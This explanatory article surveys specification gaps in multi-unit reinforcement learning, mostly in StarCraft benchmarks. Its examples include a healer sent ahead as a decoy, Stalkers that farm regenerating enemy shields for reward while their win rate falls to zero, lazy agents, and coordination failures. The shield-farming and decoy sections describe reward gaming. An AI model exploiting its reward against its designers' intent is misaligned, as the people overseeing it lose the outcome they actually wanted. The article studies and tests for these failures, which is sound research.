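# Specification gaps and rare unsafe behaviour in reinforcement-learning policies that control several units

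## What are multi-unit policies and specification gaps?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trial and error. The program takes actions in an environment, usually simulated, and receives a number, called the reward, that scores how well it is doing. Over many thousands of attempts, it shifts towards the actions that brought more reward. Researchers have applied it to video games, autonomous driving and the scheduling of factory jobs.

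A multi-unit policy is a learned rule that controls a team of bodies. Each body is a *unit*, such as a soldier in a game or a robot in a warehouse. Designers usually train the whole team on a single number, the *team reward*, which rarely captures everything they want. For example, a warehouse operator wants the robots to deliver quickly and keep clear of the fire exits, but may reward only the deliveries. A *specification gap* is a difference between what the designers require and what the reward or the written requirements specify. A policy can score very well on average and still do something unwanted in an uncommon situation because nobody thought to forbid it.

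### One unit learning alone

The *state* is the full description of the environment at one moment. In a battle game it would hold the position and health of everyone on the map. The unit itself often receives only part of this, its *observation*, and then takes an *action*. The *policy* is the rule that maps what the unit observes to what it does. A run from a starting state to the end is an *episode*, and the *return* is the reward added up over that episode, with later rewards discounted where the method does so:

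r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. In *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge*, Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues (2019) set it to 0.99, so a reward 100 steps away counts about 37 per cent as much as the same reward now.

Many methods work through the *action value*, or Q-value. Q(s, a) is the return to expect from taking action a in state s and following the policy from there on. Q-learning, the best-known way to learn these values, starts from arbitrary guesses and corrects one guess after every step:

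Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, the maximum is over the next actions a′, and α sets the size of the correction. Suppose the current guess is 5, the step brings a reward of 1, the best next action has a value of 10, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.1. The new estimate is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, so the guess moves a tenth of the way from 5 to 10, to 5.5. After training, the unit takes the action with the highest value.

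A table of Q-values works only for very small problems. In larger ones, a neural network estimates the Q-values, including those for states that did not appear in training. The quality of these estimates depends on the length of training and the settings used. Policy gradient methods, the other large family, adjust the policy directly and output action probabilities. Both families learn from the reward, so a requirement that is not reflected in the reward has no direct influence on what the unit learns.

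### Several units and one reward

For a team, the standard formal model is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, defines it by the following parts (with one letter changed here):

- I, a finite set of units;
- S, the states, with a distribution b₀ that supplies the starting state of each episode;
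- Aᵢ, the actions open to unit i, where one action from every unit makes up a joint action **a**;
- T(s, **a**, s′), the probability that joint action **a** in state s leads to state s′;
- R(s, **a**), the team reward, a single number;
- Zᵢ, the observations that unit i can receive, and O, the probability of each combination of observations given the joint action and the state it led to;
- H, the number of steps in an episode, and γ, the discount factor.

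Researchers use "agent" for the decision-maker attached to each body. Each body in the games discussed below has one agent, so "unit" can refer to both.

Each unit has a local policy, which maps the history of its own observations and actions to its next action. The local policies together form the joint policy, and a solution is a joint policy with the highest expected return from the start of the episode. In the cooperative setting, all units receive the same reward, which *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) writes as r(s, **a**, i) = r(s, **a**, j) for any two units i and j. A soldier that hid behind a rock receives the same reward as the one that won the fight, so it is hard to work out whose action earned it, a difficulty known as the credit assignment problem.

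The model does not specify what a unit is for. A unit is a medic because its action set includes healing and because healing restores health under T. The model does not include the requirement that a medic stay behind the soldiers unless R penalises leaving that position.

Checking all the joint policies is also infeasible. If two units each have two actions and two possible observations, and episodes last only five steps, then by Amato's counting each unit has 31 possible observation histories and so 2³¹ deterministic policies, about two billion. The pair has 2⁶² joint policies, more than four quintillion. In practice, training samples episodes instead. The distribution b₀ therefore matters a good deal, because it determines which *configurations* (combinations of unit types, numbers, positions, health and opponents) often start an episode and which almost never do.

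### Training together, acting alone

Amato sorts training methods by when a unit may use information from the rest of the team. With centralised training and execution, one controller receives all the observations and chooses every action. This allows tight coordination but scales badly, since ten units with ten actions each have ten billion joint actions. With decentralised training and execution, each unit learns separately and treats its teammates as part of the environment. This is simple, but the teammates are learning too, so the environment keeps changing. Independent Q-learning, the simplest such method, is not guaranteed to converge, though Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020), in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, call it a surprisingly strong baseline in practice.

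The most common arrangement is a compromise called centralised training for decentralised execution. During training in a simulator, the learning algorithm can use the full state and every unit's history, but afterwards each unit acts only on its own history. In QMIX, for example, a method by Rashid and colleagues, each unit has a network that scores its own actions, and during training a "mixing" network combines the scores of the chosen actions into one value for the team. The mixing weights are never negative, so a higher score for one unit never lowers the team's value. The team's estimated value is therefore highest when every unit takes its own top-scoring action, so the mixing network isn't needed after training. An older method, value decomposition networks, adds the scores instead. In both methods, only the combined value is strictly a forecast of the return.

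*Parameter sharing* is a separate choice, in which all units run copies of one network. An identifying number in each unit's observation lets the copies behave differently. Sharing speeds up learning but makes it somewhat harder for units to specialise. In a team of ten with a single medic, only a tenth of the experience that shapes the shared network comes from the medic while everyone is alive. *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2026) uses "centralised training" to mean a shared Q-network, whereas most authors use it to mean training with access to the full state.

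### The StarCraft test bed

Much of the research on such teams uses the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, or SMAC, which Samvelyan and colleagues built on the strategy game StarCraft II. SMAC has 14 scenarios, each a small battle without the game's economy or construction. The learned policies control one army and a script controls the other. An episode ends when one army is dead or time runs out, and a timeout counts as a defeat for the learned policies. The default reward gives points for damaging enemy units, killing them and winning the battle.

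SMAC's enemy nominally plays at the "very difficult" level, but the setting made no difference when Michalski, Christianos and Albrecht (2023) tested it for *SMAClite*, a lightweight re-implementation of SMAC. They changed the difficulty level in three scenarios and then removed the computer player altogether, and the enemy units behaved exactly as before. The researchers are reasonably certain that the enemies against which SMAC policies learn their tactics follow one standing order, to march towards a point and attack whatever they meet.

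In the MMM2 scenario, a team of one Medivac, two Marauders and seven Marines fights one Medivac, three Marauders and eight Marines. Marines and Marauders are soldiers. Marauders survive more damage than Marines and hit harder, but attack more slowly. The Medivac is a flying healer. All units can move in four directions or stop. Soldiers can also attack enemies within a range of 6, while the Medivac can heal teammates but cannot attack. If the Medivac departs from its healing role, it therefore does so through where it flies and which teammates it leaves unhealed.

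Each unit observes a circle of radius 9 on a map of width 32. It receives the distance, relative position, health and type of every living unit inside the circle, along with the last actions of teammates there. It receives no information about units outside the circle, so a distant teammate looks the same as a dead one.

### A medic that flies ahead

Researchers have described the normal behaviour of trained Medivacs fairly well. In *Learning Implicit Credit Assignment for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the Medivac switched between teammates and favoured those with low health. In *QFree* (2023), it tended to heal damaged front-line units first. Michalski and colleagues saw their Medivac hide behind the others as soon as its own health got low, because the enemy treats it as a priority target. These descriptions are interpretations of selected replays by people who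 know the game, and none includes a count of how often the Medivac did something else.

The following sections use an invented example of a medic in such a team. In nearly all episodes, it hovers behind the soldiers and heals them. In a few configurations, such as when the soldiers start badly hurt and the enemy is close, it flies out in front and the enemies fire at it, leaving the soldiers free to shoot back. None of the three accounts above reports a Medivac doing this.

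A policy could plausibly learn to use a healer as a decoy, because learned decoys are common in StarCraft. *Multiagent Bidirectionally-Coordinated Nets* (2017) described a "cover attack" in which one unit draws fire while the others do the damage. In *S2RL* (2022), six melee fighters faced 24 enemies in a narrow passage. One fighter left the group and kept moving, which drew some enemies away while its teammates fought the rest. Those decoys were all fighters, but a healer would be a good decoy against an enemy that shoots healers first.

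A unit's *usual role* can mean what its type does in most episodes or what the designers expect of it. The two coincide for this medic, but if training had produced a medic that flew in front nine times out of ten, flying in front would be usual in the first sense and still surprise the designers. *Role diversion* here means a unit acting outside its usual role. The term is descriptive, not established, and doesn't imply that the behaviour is good or bad. Flying ahead may be a clever move in a game where only winning matters, but it is a violation if the medic stands for an operator's only rescue drone, even at the same win rate.

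### Three causes that look alike

A recording of the medic flying ahead is not enough to tell why it did so. The reward may omit the requirement to protect it. If the team is rewarded for damage and victory but not penalised for losing the medic, sending it ahead can be the best available policy, and longer training will only make the behaviour more dependable. Michalski and colleagues found a gap of this kind in their version of MMM2, where the designed maximum return was 20 but a trained team averaged 24.63. The team killed the enemy Medivac last, and sometimes even stopped shooting at enemy soldiers so that the Medivac could heal them, because it could then earn more reward by damaging them again.

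In other cases the reward is adequate but the policy generalises badly. Healing from behind would have earned more, but the network rarely or never met this configuration in training, and it overestimates the value of "move forward". The medic flies ahead and dies early, and the team loses a battle it could have won. Michalski and colleagues give a rough example, since they also moved their trained teams from SMAClite into the original SMAC without retraining. In the narrow-passage scenario, the mean return fell from 20.25 to 4.48. The team had learned to hold a line across the passage, and the enemies in the original game are much better at getting around it. The two environments also treat enemy healing differently when they compute reward, so part of such a drop may not reflect bad play. In one scenario with suicide bombers on both sides, the return did not fall at all.

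The remaining possibility is a *coordination failure*, which Gross and colleagues define as incompatible choices that defeat the shared objective although each unit chooses the action it estimates to be best. A small payoff table from Rashid and colleagues gives an example. Two units each choose A or B. The team gets 2 if both choose A, 8 if both choose B, and 1 if they differ. If the first unit's estimates fit a partner that plays A and the second unit's fit a partner that plays B, the first chooses A, the second chooses B, and the team gets 1, the worst result in the table. In the battle, the medic moves up because the soldiers advanced at that point in most of its training, while the soldiers fall back because the medic usually stayed behind. Once they are more than nine units apart, the medic cannot tell whether the soldiers retreated or died.

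The return only partly separates these cases. An omitted requirement typically leaves the return high, so a test that looks for low returns will miss the problem, a limit of reward-based tests that Gross and colleagues acknowledge. Bad generalisation and clashing choices tend to lower the return, but they also note that a low return alone cannot show whether the units' choices were incompatible or one unit played poorly. Bad generalisation and clashing choices can also overlap, since units may clash because the behaviour that coordinated them in familiar configurations does not carry over to a rare one.

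One episode can also involve all three. For example, the reward may not penalise losing a medic, the starting layout may be one that almost never occurred in training, and the soldiers may retreat just as the medic advances. The medic then dies alone in front. A penalty for losing medics would close the gap in the reward, but it might well leave the soldiers' retreat unchanged.

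## Why would a team reward pull a unit out of its usual role?

Under a team reward, a medic's healing raises the return only because healed soldiers live longer, do more damage and win more often. The medic's survival matters for a similar reason, since a living medic can heal again. If some other behaviour would bring a higher expected return in a particular configuration, training favours that behaviour there, even if it gets the medic killed.

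To put this more exactly, let V(s) be the expected return from state s onwards. Keeping the medic alive in that state is worth

V(s with the medic alive) − V(s with the medic dead)

and no more. Early in a hard battle, the difference may be large. When the last enemy is about to fall, it is close to zero, and a policy trained on the team reward has no reason to protect the medic at that point.

Units usually increase the team reward by playing their expected roles, which is why trained teams usually look sensible. In *ROMA*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2020) trained teams in which a network computes three numbers for each unit, called its role, from the unit's current observations. In MMM2, the scenario with one Medivac and nine soldiers, these roles were random at first. After about six million training steps, the Medivac's role had moved away from the soldiers' roles, and the team began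 to win. The roles of Marauders and Marines separated later, and the win rate rose further. The training objective also contained two terms that encourage units to specialise, so the team reward alone did not produce these roles. The published pictures show the roles only at the first step of a battle, so they do not show whether the Medivac kept to its job once the fighting got difficult.

### What SMAC's default reward counts

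SMAC's default reward for one step, in raw points, is

r = (health that enemy units lost) + 10 × (enemy units killed) + 200 if the team has just won.

*Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the formula in this form. Health here includes shields, an extra layer of protection that some units have. Michalski and colleagues explain that SMAC then divides the reward by the sum of the enemies' total health and shields and all the possible bonuses, and multiplies the result by 20. This scales every term equally, so it cannot change which behaviour is best, and the examples below use raw points.

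The formula has no term for the team's own losses, but the documentation is not entirely clear. The final version of the SMAC paper by Samvelyan and colleagues lists the same three items, while an earlier version also mentioned damage received and a negative reward for allied deaths. The code supports both versions, according to *UneVEn* (2020), a paper on exploration in multi-unit learning. With the setting "reward_only_positive" on, the code deducts nothing for the team's own losses. With it off, the code subtracts 10 points times an adjustable factor for each dead teammate, and also deducts for health that teammates lose. *UneVEn* describes the default as deliberately leaving out any punishment for losing allies.

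The same paper tried the alternative with the factor set to 0 and to 0.5. On some maps, either value gave better results than the default, so penalizing a team for losing units doesn't necessarily make it win less. But the improvement at 0 can't come from that penalty, because a factor of 0 removes it. Switching the setting off also changes how the code handles enemy healing, which may explain the improvement.

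Reward functions differ in other environments. *Self-Supervised On-Policy Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Proximal Policy Optimisation* (2026) describes SMAX, a similar benchmark, as also rewarding enemy damage and victory by default. DI-engine, a reinforcement-learning library with its own version of the SMAC reward, subtracts the team's health loss from the enemy's. In *Learning Individual Intrinsic Reward in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a sparser SMAC reward depends on a few events, including the loss of a teammate. Two papers can therefore both report results "on SMAC" even though their policies were trained with different penalties for losing a unit.

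MAgent2, a simulator of large battles, departs further from a team reward by giving each unit its own. By default, a unit loses 0.1 for dying and gains 0.2 for attacking an opponent. A decoy would be penalised for dying and gain nothing from its teammates' success, so it would have little incentive to sacrifice itself. It would also have much less incentive to help other units, and Farama, the organisation that documents the simulator, warns that coordination is difficult for this reason.

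### The medic in numbers

This example uses the medic from the previous section, in one of the rare configurations where it flies ahead. All the numbers are invented, and the example omits discounting to keep the sums short.

| | Healing from behind | Flying ahead as a decoy |
|---|---|---|
| Points from damage and kills | 150 | 155 |
| Chance of winning | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Expected win bonus | 180 | 192 |
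| Expected return | 330 | 347 |
| Chance that the medic dies | 0.10 | 0.95 |

Using the medic as a decoy is worth 17 more points. The bottom row does not affect this comparison because the reward does not penalise the medic's death itself. A policy that has learned these values correctly will send the medic ahead every time.

The medic flies ahead because doing so wins more battles. The points for damage, which are only there to make learning easier, are not to blame, because the decoy also scores higher (0.92 to 0.80) under SMAC's sparse option, which gives +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

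Now suppose the designers subtract c points whenever the medic dies. Healing is then worth 330 − 0.10c and acting as a decoy 347 − 0.95c, so healing is worth more only when c exceeds 17/0.85 = 20. A 10-point penalty leaves the decoy role ahead, 337.5 to 329, while a 30-point penalty puts healing ahead, 327 to 318.5. With the factor at 0.5, *UneVEn* subtracts 5 points for a dead teammate, which would be too little by itself to change the choice. Its deduction for lost health could favour either role, since a decoy medic loses its own health but spares the soldiers'.

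The threshold of 20 points applies only to this configuration. In a harder battle, the decoy might raise the chance of winning from 0.60 to 0.80, with everything else unchanged. The gain would then be 5 + 40 = 45 points and the threshold about 53. If a designer had chosen a penalty of 30 after studying the first battle, the policy would keep the medic back in that battle but still sacrifice it in the second.

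### When damage pays more than winning

The decoy medic serves the designers' goal, but in other cases the points for damage lead the team away from it. In *Off-Policy Correction For Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zawalski, Michalewski and colleagues (2021) trained three Stalkers, which shoot from a distance, against five Zealots, which are much stronger at close quarters. After a short period of training, the team was good at the sensible tactic of shooting, running away and shooting again, and it won almost every battle. Then its return began to climb quickly while its win rate fell. The final median win rate over ten training runs was 0 per cent, while three other algorithms had win rates between 98 and 100 per cent on the same scenario.

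The Stalkers had stopped killing the Zealots. A Zealot's shield grows back if nobody hits it for a while, so a team that keeps the Zealots alive can earn points from the same shields repeatedly. By the formula above, a team that spares all five gives up 50 points in kill bonuses, 200 for the win and the points for whatever health the Zealots have left. In a long enough episode, hitting regrown shields can earn more than that.

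The trick may earn even more reward because of a detail in the code. When enemy shields grow back, the enemies' lost health for that step becomes negative, and *UneVEn* explains that the default reward takes the absolute value of the step's total to keep it positive. Taken literally, this means that a step in which the shields regain 3 points and nobody fires earns the team 3 points. The team could then earn reward both when the shields recover and when it shoots them down again.

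SMAC's designers saw this behaviour themselves, according to a first-hand account in *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which also mentions a later patch. Michalski and colleagues' MMM2 team had earned reward in much the same way, by letting the enemy Medivac heal the damage the team had dealt.

Like the decoy medic, these Stalkers have left their usual role, but their behaviour is easier to detect because it makes the win rate collapse. Rewarding only wins also removes their incentive. The decoy medic is harder to detect because it raises the win rate along with the return.

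### A unit that does nothing

The medic that acts as a decoy has a correct estimate of what earns reward. A unit can also drift out of its role because training never established how its actions affected the team reward. This is the credit assignment problem again, and it tends to produce a unit that contributes nothing.

Suppose, with invented numbers once more, that one well-timed heal adds 5 points to the return on average. The other nine units are still exploring, so the return varies between episodes with a standard deviation of 50. If the learner compares n episodes with the heal and n without it, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 50 × √(2/n). The 5-point effect is twice the standard error when n is 800. If only one episode in a thousand starts in this configuration, collecting both sets takes 1.6 million episodes. Real algorithms need fewer because they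 carry over what they learn from similar states and use value estimates to reduce the noise, but the medic's contribution is still a small part of the signal they learn from.

Early in training, the problem can reinforce itself. Once the soldiers have learned to win some battles without the medic's help, a medic that still moves at random may get in their way or draw the enemy towards them. Returns are lower in the episodes where it moves most, so "stop" gets the highest estimated value. The medic then tries little else and never learns how much reward healing would earn, but it still receives the full team reward. "Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning" calls this the "lazy agent" problem.

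Some methods try to isolate each unit's contribution. COMA, for example, compares the value of a unit's action with the value of its other possible actions while its teammates' actions stay fixed. This doesn't guarantee that the unit learns a sensible role. Samvelyan and colleagues tested three algorithms in MMM, a scenario with nine soldiers and one Medivac, a healing unit, on each side. QMIX learned to protect its Medivac from damage. COMA and independent Q-learning did not, yet they still won most of their battles, with median win rates of 79 and 56 per cent, compared with 100 per cent for QMIX. Whether a team protects its healer therefore depends on the learning algorithm as well as the reward.

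A penalty for losing the medic would not correct a lazy medic, which is rarely in danger, and a very large penalty could make a medic lazy. Suppose that with an idle medic the team gets 120 points from damage and kills and has a 0.80 chance of winning, for an expected total of 280 points, and the medic dies with probability 0.02. Healing adds 50 points but raises the probability of death by 0.08. Once the penalty exceeds 50/0.08 = 625 points, the team's expected reward is higher if the medic stays out of the battle than if it heals.

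A unit that stands still in a replay may be lazy, or it may be waiting as part of a plan. A tester can check by rerunning the configuration with the unit's actions replaced by "stop". If the return does not fall, the unit was adding nothing.

### Two sacrifices that researchers reported

Wang and colleagues built an unusually large scenario to test their method with many units. Six Stalkers and four Zealots faced 30 Zerglings, which are small, weak fighters, and ten Banelings, which are suicide bombers whose explosions hurt everything nearby. The team learned to sacrifice two Zealots, which walked forward one at a time so that no blast caught both. The other units kept their distance until every Baneling had exploded. The experiment used SMAC's default reward, so by the formula above, the team lost no points for the two dead Zealots and gained 100 points in kill bonuses alone for the ten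 dead Banelings.

The researchers present the sacrifice as one of the sub-tasks in a winning strategy and as a reason their method does well. When the first Zealot went forward, its three role numbers were far from those of the other units. In their terms, the Zealot had taken on a new role, not abandoned its role. Anyone who wanted to use such learned roles to detect role diversion would first have to decide which of them a Zealot should have.

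The other case comes from Zawalski and colleagues' work on the MA-Trace algorithm. It uses "corridor", the narrow-passage battle in which *S2RL* found its decoy, with six Zealots against 24 Zerglings. SMAC's designers expected a winning team to hold the passage, where the enemy's numbers would matter less. The Zealots trained with MA-Trace split up instead. One or two drew most of the Zerglings to the other side of the map and died there, while the stronger group hid in a corner and dealt with the few enemies that came its way. The remaining Zerglings then moved on to the far side and waited, and the hidden Zealots attacked from behind and killed them one by one.

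The trick probably works partly because the enemy is scripted. If SMAC's enemy units march towards a point and attack whatever they meet, as Michalski and colleagues believe, they would follow the bait, continue to their destination and never search for the other Zealots. A human opponent would be more likely to notice that some were missing. The team's median win rate was 91 per cent. Two other algorithms reached 98 and 100 per cent on the same scenario, but win rates alone do not show whether their units made similar sacrifices.

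Neither paper gives a figure for how often the sacrifice happened, or for how the same team would have done without it.

Zawalski and colleagues call the corridor strategy interesting, and they list sacrificing a unit to deceive the opponent among the techniques that their algorithm shares with professional players. In the same appendix, they call the shield trick undesired. Both behaviours increased the reward, and SMAC's designers had not planned either of them. The obvious difference is that the corridor strategy won battles and the shield trick lost them. Judging behaviour by whether it wins is reasonable in a game, but it leaves out the one or two Zealots that died.

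### Skill or violation?

There is a good case for treating such behaviour as skill. The stated aim of SMAC is to win as often as possible, and units in StarCraft are expendable. An earlier version included a scenario, seven Zealots against 32 Banelings, in which its designers say the Zealots have to sacrifice themselves. QMIX learned to spread the Zealots out so that each explosion hurt as few of them as possible, and its median win rate was 100 per cent. COMA and independent Q-learning did not spread them out enough, and reached 79 and 50 per cent. The HLSMAC benchmark goes further by basing its scenarios on classical stratagems.

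A rule that every unit must do what its type usually does would also forbid harmless and useful behaviour. When Wang and colleagues trained ten Marines against eleven, the healthiest moved forward to take the enemy's fire while the wounded shot from further back. The rule would prevent this useful division of roles, because all ten are the same type of unit.

But the case for skill depends on the units being expendable, as they are in StarCraft. It fails for an operator with only one rescue drone. *UneVEn* suggests that cautious generals may want to raise the factor that sets the penalty for a dead teammate. The right value depends on what the units are worth to their owners, which a policy cannot learn from the default reward.

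When the medic flies ahead, the team's chance of winning rises by 6 percentage points and its chance of losing the medic rises by 85. Over many battles, the team loses about 14 additional medics for each additional victory. A StarCraft player would readily accept that trade, but a rescue service would probably be appalled by it and would not learn of it from the return or the win rate.

To tell a tactic from a violation, then, a tester has to start with what the designers require of the unit, stated without reference to the return. They might require that the medic never go ahead of the soldiers, or only that the team lose no more than one medic in every 20 battles. An episode that breaks an absolute rule is a violation however well the team did. Checking a limit on the rate of losses takes many episodes, because one medic's death doesn't show whether the team exceeds the limit.

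If the behaviour breaks no requirement, the tester can check whether it works by running the same configuration many times, both with the policy as trained and with the unit held to its usual role, and comparing the results on the designers' real aim. In SMAC that means comparing win rates, because the shield trick would have counted as a success if judged by return. The trained behaviour is probably a sound tactic if it raises the win rate and a mistake if it lowers it. The comparison somewhat favours the trained behaviour, since the teammates learned to fight alongside a decoy and may play badly when the medic stays behind.

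Designers sometimes think of a requirement only after watching the replay, and hindsight can make a surprising move look like a violation. This is a good reason to write requirements down before testing starts. As an objection to calling a move a violation, it is less persuasive when the requirement was obvious to everyone but was left out of the reward, such as the requirement that a rescue service's only drone should come back.

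## Which unusual configurations break learned cooperation?

A team can also fail even when its reward matches what the designers want. Each unit's action values are roughly averages over what its teammates went on to do in training. In an unusual configuration, the teammates may act differently, so the action with the highest estimated value can be a poor one for the team.

Researchers have found that learned cooperation can fail when a teammate stops working or behaves erratically, when the team has an unusual number or mix of units, when the units meet in a symmetrical or crowded layout, or when a unit's local view hides what its teammate is doing.

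### A teammate that acts at random

In *Coach-Assisted Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Unexpected Crashed Agents*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) trained teams with QMIX in SMAC while every unit worked properly. They then tested the teams in battles where some units had "crashed", meaning those units took random actions throughout.

One of their maps has eight Marines against five Zealots. The Marines shoot from a distance, but they have half the Zealots' health and are no faster, so they do best when they take turns firing and drawing the enemy. In one replay, a Marine crashed and a healthy Marine stopped acting sensibly too, though the researchers did not count how often this happened. They suggest that training with crashes prevents this by making abnormal observations familiar. The healthy Marine had probably learned to shoot when a nearby teammate stepped back, because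 in training that teammate usually had Zealots following it. A crashed Marine steps back at random, so the healthy one would shoot at the wrong moment, and any Marine that responds to the healthy one might then go wrong as well.

They measured win rates with each unit crashing with a probability of 1, 5 or 10 per cent. They published no rate for battles without crashes, but we can estimate one. If eight units crash independently, 92 per cent of battles have no crash at the lowest setting (0.99⁸) and 43 per cent have none at the highest (0.9⁸). If we assume that a team has one win rate when no unit crashes and another when at least one does, the measured rates at 1 and 10 per cent give two equations with two unknowns. The last two columns show the solutions.

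| QMIX team and its enemy | Win rate at 1% | At 5% | At 10% | Estimate, no crash | Estimate, any crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 Stalkers against 5 Zealots | 67.0 | 61.9 | 56.9 | 68 | 26 |
| 3 Stalkers and 5 Zealots against the same | 85.3 | 64.8 | 43.6 | 92 | 7 |
| 8 Marines against 5 Zealots | 94.1 | 82.3 | 71.6 | 98 | 52 |
| 8 Stalkers against 3 Stalkers and 5 Zealots | 88.6 | 75.8 | 68.6 | 92 | 51 |

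The estimates match the 5 per cent column to within about two points, but they are rough because results varied a lot between training runs and one crash counts the same as three.

Some of this loss comes from reduced strength rather than failed cooperation, since a team with a crashed unit is weaker and may lose an evenly matched battle for that reason alone. The last two maps are better evidence about cooperation because the researchers designed them to leave the team strength to spare. The eight Stalkers had learned only to keep attacking, which is enough when all eight work. When fewer worked, they would probably have done better to split up, with some luring the Zealots away while the rest killed the enemy Stalkers. They had little reason to learn this in training because the simple tactic already won. Teams that had met crashes in training did better, so some of the loss was avoidable.

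Mguni, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Multi-Agent Policies via Selective Adversarial Fault Induction*, argue that a single failure does the most harm in a small team because it has no spare units. The estimates above only partly support this. The three Stalkers lost about 42 points and the evenly matched team of eight lost about 85, so spare strength seems to matter at least as much as team size. The timing of a failure also matters. Mguni and colleagues trained a program to choose when a unit should malfunction to do the most damage, and in a traffic simulation it concentrated the faults at intersections and at entry and exit points.

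In *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) report 82,620 experiments on robot and network control. They found that policies robust to noise in every unit's actions could fail when noise affected a single unit's observations. The single unit received a larger disturbance, so the two results are not fully comparable.

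### A teammate from another training run

Cooperation can also break down when a teammate is competent but plays in an unfamiliar way. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) studied a cooking game in which two units share a kitchen and a reward. They trained ten pairs separately and then mixed the partners. In a kitchen called Counter Circuit, the average score was 163 with the original partner and 59 with a partner from another pair. In the simplest kitchen, it fell only from 259 to 257.

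The drop may occur because the partners learned incompatible conventions, such as passing on different sides, or because a stranger's slightly different timing leads the unit into states it has never been in. When human players left plates on several counters, for example, trained units stood in a corner or kept picking up the same onion and putting it down, although they had all the skills needed to make more soup.

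To separate the effect of unfamiliar states from that of mismatched conventions, Gessler and colleagues collected states from games between strangers and started further training from them, but still trained each agent only with its original partner. The agents could therefore get used to the states without agreeing on conventions with strangers. The score with strangers rose from 59 to 140 in Counter Circuit, and from 138 to 193 in a second kitchen, where original partners scored about 200. They conclude that unfamiliar states cause most of the loss. This is convincing for the second kitchen but less so for a third, Coordination Ring, where 71 points of the original 118-point gap remained.

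Clashing conventions are easier to see when units exchange learned messages. *MetaMind* (2026) replaced one member of a trained StarCraft team with one from a separately trained population. For one of the methods tested, the messages became uninterpretable and coordination collapsed.

Later results are mixed. *PACT* (2025) reports better results with unseen groups of teammates, in tests that included SMAC maps. But *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) tested two methods meant to adapt to a new partner during play, and both adapted only weakly, even to partners trained with reinforcement learning.

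### A different number or mix of units

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-UAV Data Harvesting Under Variable Team Sizes*, Lamenza, Olivieri de Souza and Endler (2026) trained simulated drones to collect data from sensors on the ground. A mission succeeds if the drones visit every sensor in time. They trained one policy only with teams of five and another with teams of one to eight. They then tested both on missions that started with five drones, some of which failed permanently along the way. As failures became more likely, the five-drone policy's success rate fell sharply, while the other policy's stayed high.

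Division of labour probably explains why sensors are missed when a drone fails. In a team of five, a drone does well by collecting nearby sensors and leaving distant ones to a teammate, who usually reaches them sooner. If that teammate has failed, the distant sensors remain uncollected, and the surviving drone has little experience of going back for them. The reward is adequate, since it penalises every step of delay in proportion to the number of sensors still uncollected.

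A changed mix of unit types can cause a similar problem even when the number of units stays the same. Suppose the medic from the earlier sections learned its policy as the team's only healer. It flies to the most badly wounded soldier, which is sensible because no other unit will heal that soldier. If the team has two medics with this policy, both fly to the same soldier because each acts as if it were the only healer. Some of the healing is wasted, and the second most badly wounded soldier dies.

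### Two units at one door

*Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems* (Altmann, Schönberger and colleagues, 2024) describes two small gridworlds in which agents that are competent alone get in each other's way. Each agent loses 1 point per step and gains 50 for reaching a target. The learning agents observe only their own position and the nearest target's. They are trained separately, as if they came from different manufacturers, and are placed together only in the test.

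In the first gridworld, five coins lie along a quarter circle, and the two agents should collect them all in as few steps as possible. Each agent learned to head for the nearest coin. The left agent starts equally far from the coins at either end of the arc. If it picks the lower right one, the following happens:

1. The right agent is four steps closer to that coin and takes it first.
2. Both agents now head for the next coin along the arc, and the right agent is again ahead.
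3. This repeats until the right agent has collected all five coins, with the left agent trailing behind it.

The team needed 20 steps because one agent collected all the coins. When the researchers changed how the agents chose their targets, the left agent took the two upper coins and the right agent took the other three. The chase had appeared in 15 of 20 random layouts with 2 to 12 coins. Across all 20, such changes saved at least four steps on average.

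In the second gridworld, two agents start in adjoining rooms, and each has to reach a target in the other's room. Both learned the shortest path, which leads through the only door. They start equally far from the door, so they arrive together and block each other. Neither had reached its target when the episode ended after 30 steps. When one agent was forced to take a detour, both finished in 13 steps on average.

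Altmann and colleagues also tested agents that calculated their routes instead of learning them. These agents chased and blocked each other too, and in the two rooms they needed 16.8 steps on average once the researchers had altered their path costs. So the fault would affect any agent that plans as if it were alone, and the learning algorithm is not the cause. The researchers describe both cases as gaps in the specification, because the individual goals leave out the other agent. That is reasonable, although the point values were not at fault for the learning agents, since the researchers changed those agents' choice of target and left the reward alone.

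Units that have learned to avoid collisions can get stuck when they all give way to one another. In *Deadlock-Free Hybrid RL-MAPF Framework for Zero-Shot Multi-Robot Navigation*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2025) had groups of simulated robots swap sides through either a doorway or a narrow corridor five metres long. When they all slowed down to let the others pass, none went through. With four, six and eight robots, the whole group reached its goals in 16, 48 and 39 per cent of doorway runs, and in 9, 0 and 0 per cent of corridor runs. The success rate was at least 95 per cent when a central planner took over from stalled robots, so it was possible to get through the passages. The exact figures are doubtful, since the published percentages include decimals that the stated 100 runs per setting could not produce. It is also unclear why four robots did worse than eight at the doorway.

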